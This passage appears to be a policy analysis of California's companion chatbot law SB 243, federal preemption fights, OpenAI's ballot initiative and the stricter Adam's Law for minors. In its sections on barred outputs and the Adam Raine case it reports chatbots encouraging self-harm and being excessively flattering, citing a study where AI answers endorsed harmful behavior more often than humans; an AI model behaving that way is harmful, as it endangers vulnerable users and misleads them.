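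The White House has also pressed state lawmakers over pending bills, including one in Tennessee. Such pressure can stop a bill before it passes, but SB 243 was already law when Trump signed the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### Challenges under the Constitution

A company could challenge SB 243 under the Commerce Clause or the First Amendment without any action by Congress or the White House. Unlike preemption, which requires a federal law, these challenges rest on the Constitution itself.

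The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. The executive order directs the Justice Department to use this argument against state AI laws. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court largely confined the doctrine to laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders, which makes the argument harder to win. Supporters of a challenge prefer the older test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids burdens "clearly excessive" in relation to local benefits. Bullock doubts that judges would use even that test to second-guess a legislature on safety. SB 243 seems well protected under both cases because it treats California and out-of-state companies alike and aims to prevent deaths.

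The First Amendment poses a more serious threat to SB 243. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* expected challenges to the law's required disclosures. Such a case would depend partly on whether the disclosures are "purely factual" and "uncontroversial". A notice that a chatbot is artificial should easily meet that standard. The warning that chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to an opinion, though a mild one.

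If a court found that SB 243 burdened interstate commerce too heavily, Congress could pass a law permitting states to impose that burden, but it could not override a First Amendment ruling in the same way. A ruling that the government may not require warnings or limit what chatbots produce about suicide would also threaten similar rules in the federal chatbot bills. Companies that want a single national standard may therefore prefer preemption, which would remove the state's rule and leave Congress free to write its own.

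### General preemption bills in 2026

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. The order barred the framework from proposing to preempt lawful state child-safety laws, but Congress does not have to follow the framework or keep that exception. In June the administration was negotiating a broader deal, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Congress would block state AI laws and also pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and federal age verification. These measures could be a poor substitute for SB 243, because age checks might keep some children away from companion chatbots but would not protect suicidal adults.

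The most detailed general proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on June 4. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) described it as a 269-page discussion draft for gathering comments before the two introduced a bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

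This wording separates laws on building models from laws on using them, and SB 243 is mostly a law on use. It applies to operators, whether or not they built the model. An operator that builds its own model, as OpenAI does, could argue that SB 243 regulates development in practice because retraining the model is the best way to prevent harmful output. The argument has some technical merit, but SB 243 does not prescribe a method, and an operator could instead use filters or a separate crisis-detection system. A court would have to stretch the word "targeting" to cover a law that sets no rules for training models. The draft would threaten California's laws on model developers much more directly.

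Some of the draft's contents have since moved into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported in July that the act would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models. Companion chatbots are not the bill's main subject.

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted any general preemption law. House plans that emerged in late November would reportedly preserve stronger state laws. If the final text does so for companion chatbots, SB 243 would survive. But a clause that preserves only stronger protections for minors, like the one in the KIDS Act, might not preserve the protocol's protection of adults. Members have only weeks to settle the wording before the current Congress ends.

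### The case for a single national rule

According to the executive order's opening section, 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and some states regulate beyond their borders. For example, a small companion chatbot company serving California and New York must already follow two sets of rules, and New York's will become stricter in January 2027. The company may not know where every user is, so its cheapest option could be to follow the strictest rule everywhere. New York's legislature would then in effect decide what a teenager in Ohio can use, although Ohioans didn't elect it. Large companies can pay for the extra lawyers and engineers, so differing state rules may also protect them from new competitors.

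Opponents of preemption can accept much of this and still object to removing state laws before Congress has replaced them. MultiState agreed that one national standard would be preferable to 50, but said that no federal framework existed. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general, said that if Congress wants a national framework, "it should pass one." If the 2025 moratorium had become law and applied to California, families there could have lost SB 243's protections for up to ten years with no federal rule in their place.

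The patchwork argument is also stronger for rules on training models than for rules on notices and crisis referrals. A developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, so conflicting training rules could be a real burden nationwide. Operators can more easily vary notices and referrals by location, and they can mostly follow the California and New York rules together. An operator that gives New York's notices to everyone and publishes California's protocol has met many of the duties in both states. A federal rule that states could not exceed would save it some work, but Californians would gain only if that rule protected users of every age and let injured families sue.

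## How has Padilla defended state authority, and what has California done with it?

Steve Padilla argues that lawmakers waited too long to regulate social media, that Congress has left chatbots unregulated, and that AI changes too quickly for rules that are hard to amend. He relied most on the last argument in a dispute with OpenAI, which proposed a ballot initiative in December 2025 that would have made SB 243 harder to change. California has since enacted Adam's Law, which Padilla wrote with two Assembly members. It regulates children's use of companion chatbots much more strictly than SB 243.

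### Padilla's arguments against preemption

In early June 2025, as SB 243 neared a vote in the state Senate, Padilla told Axios that he couldn't think of "a more irresponsible or stupid thing to do at this juncture" than to pass the proposed moratorium. He said that lawmakers had "missed an opportunity with the advent of social media" and now had a chance to act in time. Asked whether states should sue if the moratorium passed, he said every option was on the table. Alex Padilla, the US senator, objected in the same article that the moratorium did not belong in a budget bill.

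The comparison with social media is a good reason to regulate early, but it doesn't show that states should do it rather than Congress. Some companies have also acted voluntarily. After families sued them, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 and OpenAI added parental controls, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). But companies can reverse voluntary changes at any time, and they made these only after teenagers had died.

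Padilla's second argument, about federal inaction, does favor the states. On December 11, 2025, hours before President Trump signed his executive order, 20 California lawmakers sent a letter asking the state's members of Congress to resist preemption. They offered to help write federal rules "through a partnership that respects state authority", according to Government Technology's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*. State Senator Scott Wiener led the effort, and Padilla's campaign lists Padilla as a signatory. Padilla does not appear to have commented on the order. Government Technology quoted three other legislators on it, and Padilla's statement about OpenAI that day does not mention it.

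Padilla made the argument most bluntly on August 31, 2026, when the legislature passed Adam's Law. In his office's *A Victory for Children*, he said that Washington was catering to "tech oligarchs" while California was "filling the regulatory void". "Regulatory void" was a fair description because Congress had enacted no chatbot law by then, although the House had passed the KIDS Act two months earlier. The argument would be much weaker if Congress enacted strong rules of its own.

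In a May 2025 letter to House leaders, which Padilla did not sign, members of the California Legislature (2025) also argued that the Constitution lets Congress displace state rules when it regulates AI companies, but does not let it simply order states to stop legislating. They cited *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The argument is plausible against a moratorium that sets no federal rules, though a court might uphold one by reading it as giving companies a right to operate free of state rules. The argument would not protect SB 243 from a federal law that set its own duties for chatbot companies.

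### OpenAI's ballot initiative

Padilla's third argument is that legislators must be able to revise AI rules as the technology changes. OpenAI's initiative tested that argument within California. Thomas Hiltachk filed the measure for the company on December 5, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. The initiative largely repeated SB 243, which had not yet taken effect.

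Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, had already proposed a stricter initiative. Whichever measure won more votes would have canceled the other. Ballotpedia (2025) reported that the legislature could have amended Common Sense's measure by a simple majority but would have needed two-thirds to amend OpenAI's. OpenAI said in its filing that opponents of AI had tried to block SB 243 (Wolffe, *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*), presenting its initiative as a defense of the law.

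Padilla rejected that account. In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, published by his office, he called the initiative "cynically designed to hijack my legislation" and said SB 243 was meant only as a first step. He also compared the initiative to the push for preemption, saying that Silicon Valley, having failed in Congress, was "trying to freeze future efforts here in California".

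The comparison is only partly right. Both measures would have taken power from the state legislature, but the moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing SB 243, while the initiative would have kept the law's protections and needed voters' approval. The initiative's freeze would also have been incomplete, because a bill could still have passed with two-thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. Adam's Law later won 39 votes in the Senate and 64 in the Assembly. Still, the higher threshold would have given companies more leverage over what went into a bill, because 14 senators could have blocked it by withholding their votes, instead of 20.

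Padilla said the initiative would write the protections into the state constitution, and CalMatters described a later version the same way. But the California Secretary of State (2026) classified the measure as an initiative statute when clearing it for signatures. Padilla's point about revision applies whether the measure was a statute or a constitutional amendment, because critics of the later version said it too would have required a two-thirds vote for any change.

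That later version came from an agreement on January 9, 2026, when the two sponsors, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would have required age checks, parental controls, independent audits and safeguards against emotional manipulation, and the attorney general would have enforced them. CalMatters reported that Common Sense gave up bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation.

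Padilla was much more supportive of this version. In *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*, published by his office, he called the agreement "a significant breakthrough" and praised its audits and parental controls. He still wanted the legislature to pass the rules, because hearings let the public comment and an ordinary statute is easier to update.

The initiative never reached the voters. The state cleared it for signature gathering on February 10, and two days later Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to pursue it. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and its allies were still urging OpenAI to withdraw it fully, partly because it would have limited families' ability to sue. Both sponsors had halted the effort by July, according to the Assembly committee.

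### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

Adam's Law grew out of both the initiative and AB 1064, the children's bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had written AB 1064 to stop companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual interactions, among other harms. Government Technology reported that Newsom's main concern was that the bill would amount to a ban on minors' use. That concern was reasonable, since almost any general chatbot could foreseeably produce such output at some point. Newsom promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

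Padilla first tried a narrower change, SB 300, which would have required operators to keep chatbots from exposing minors to any sexually explicit material and would have tightened age checks. The Senate passed it 38 to 0, according to *State Senate Advances Legislation Strengthening California's Landmark Protections for Children*, from Padilla's office. Its fate in the Assembly is unclear, but Adam's Law has since deleted the part of SB 243 on sexual content that SB 300 was meant to strengthen.

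Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then wrote SB 1119, which took much of its framework from the abandoned initiative. They named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI. AB 1064's rules depended on what a chatbot was capable of doing. Adam's Law instead requires operators to take reasonable measures against specified harms, so a company can keep serving children. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026.

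### What Adam's Law requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and protects everyone under 18. Most of its duties apply only to operators that let children use their chatbots. An operator that excludes children must publicly explain how it checks users' ages.

**Age.** An operator must either determine each user's age, normally from an age-bracket signal that a phone's operating system or app store sends to the app, or give every user the protections meant for children. Few general services will choose the second option, because it would put adults under the same time limits. Either way, an operator can no longer avoid its duties by not knowing that a user is a child. SB 243 allowed this, which was one of the main complaints about it.

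Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess its risks to children and document what it did to reduce them. The risks include physical, financial and severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. An operator that tests only against public benchmarks must explain why. The public will see a high-level safety policy, but the operator does not have to publish the assessment.

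By default, the chatbot must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, keep push notifications off, and not carry memories from one conversation to the next. Operators with effective safeguards can give 16- and 17-year-olds the memory feature. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent's account is linked.

**Crisis response.** The operator must refer a child to a crisis service. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a helpline. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators must alert parents to such threats, but the law's text lets them offer the helpline instead. Once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations,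 it must notify a parent where practicable. It must then keep the relevant records for at least three years, which could give a family evidence for a lawsuit.

**Barred outputs.** Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward children. Among other things, a chatbot must not:

- encourage self-harm, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- express or simulate romantic interest;
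- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often;
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- use praise or flattery out of proportion to the context.

The rule on breaks and returning restores part of the ban on manipulative engagement that legislators cut from SB 243. The rule on flattery responds to evidence that chatbots are too agreeable. The Assembly committee cited a study in *Science* in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. But "excessive" praise is hard to define, so a company could challenge this rule as vague under the First Amendment more easily than a crisis-referral requirement.

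The sexual content rule may be narrower than SB 243's in one respect. It covers child sexual abuse material and "obscene matter", and the legal test for obscenity excludes some explicit images that SB 243 covered. But it also covers obscene text, and the ban on romantic interest covers much of the role-play that SB 243 missed.

Adam's Law also prohibits operators from selling children's personal information or using it to target ads in chats. Operators may still show labeled ads related to the current conversation.

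Independent auditors must check compliance every two years, but operators have until January 1, 2029, to complete the first audit of an existing chatbot. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can demand the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and the applicable version depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027.

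### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and barred outputs, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. They must prove actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Families can no longer claim SB 243's minimum award of $1,000 per violation.

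Adam's Law makes violations more expensive for operators but often makes a lawsuit less valuable to a family. In the case of the 15-year-old who chats for four hours a day over ten days without a reminder, if a court counted one violation per day, prosecutors could seek up to $50,000 for negligence or $150,000 for intentional violations. A family that proved $4,000 in counseling costs would recover $4,000, while SB 243 could have given it $10,000. If counseling had cost $600, the family could not sue for that loss.

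### When it replaces parts of SB 243

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties toward users known to be minors, which cover AI disclosure, break reminders and sexually explicit content. The rest of SB 243 stays in force, including the suicide protocol and the right to sue.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 243's three duties toward known minors end; the age rule takes effect |
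| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings, crisis response, barred outputs and advertising limits begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's public complaint system and operators' first interface tests |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots |
| January 1, 2032 | Audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

These dates seem to leave a gap in which neither law would require an operator to remind a user it knows is 13 to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed the year before. The replacement duties begin six months later. The suicide protocol would still apply in the meantime, and companies might keep their existing reminders. The legislature could close the gap with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

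The gap complicates Padilla's argument about revision. California replaced a central part of SB 243 less than eleven months after Newsom signed it, much faster than Congress has moved. But quick revision can also leave children less protected for a time.

### Support and objections

OpenAI endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) wrote that California could set a strong standard "in the absence of federal action", which is close to Padilla's argument. But the company was also calling on Congress to set mandatory national rules for advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

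OpenAI also had a product at stake. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) described memory as integral to ChatGPT for Teens, which it had launched ten days earlier, and praised legislators for trying to preserve responsible uses of memory. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relayed a Politico report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sought to speak with the governor the week before the vote. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. Legislators amended the bill that Friday, in part to narrow when families could sue, but there is no evidence that Altman caused the changes.

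Other companies and trade groups had objected to earlier versions. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill too prescriptive, TechNet complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said it would cost start-ups too much. The final law removes SB 243's duties toward known minors, which addresses TechNet's complaint. The audit exemption helps start-ups, but they must still assess risks and build parental controls.

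Oakland Privacy and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted a stronger bill and offered support only if legislators amended it. As with SB 243, the final version was weaker. The July version required annual audits, allowed punitive damages and gave qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data. The final law requires audits only every two years and drops the other two provisions. Without research access, outsiders will have little beyond company summaries to judge whether the safeguards work.

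### Is Adam's Law a national blueprint?

Padilla said that Adam's Law "stands to become the national blueprint", but it is too early to tell. New York's October 2026 law also restricts how chatbots behave with minors, and it takes effect six months before most of Adam's Law. This is weak evidence that California influenced New York. New York's legislature normally finishes its main session in June, so it probably passed its bill before California had settled its text, and restrictions on features for minors were already common in proposals elsewhere. Stronger evidence would be another state adopting California's more distinctive rules, such as the two-hour daily limit or keeping memory off by default, but most legislatures will not meet again until January 2027.

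The law's protections may spread to other states sooner through companies' products. A company that has built time limits and parental controls for California can offer them in every state at little extra cost, and may prefer that to maintaining two versions. Children elsewhere would then gain protections that their own legislatures had not passed. Supporters of preemption object to this kind of influence by one state over others.
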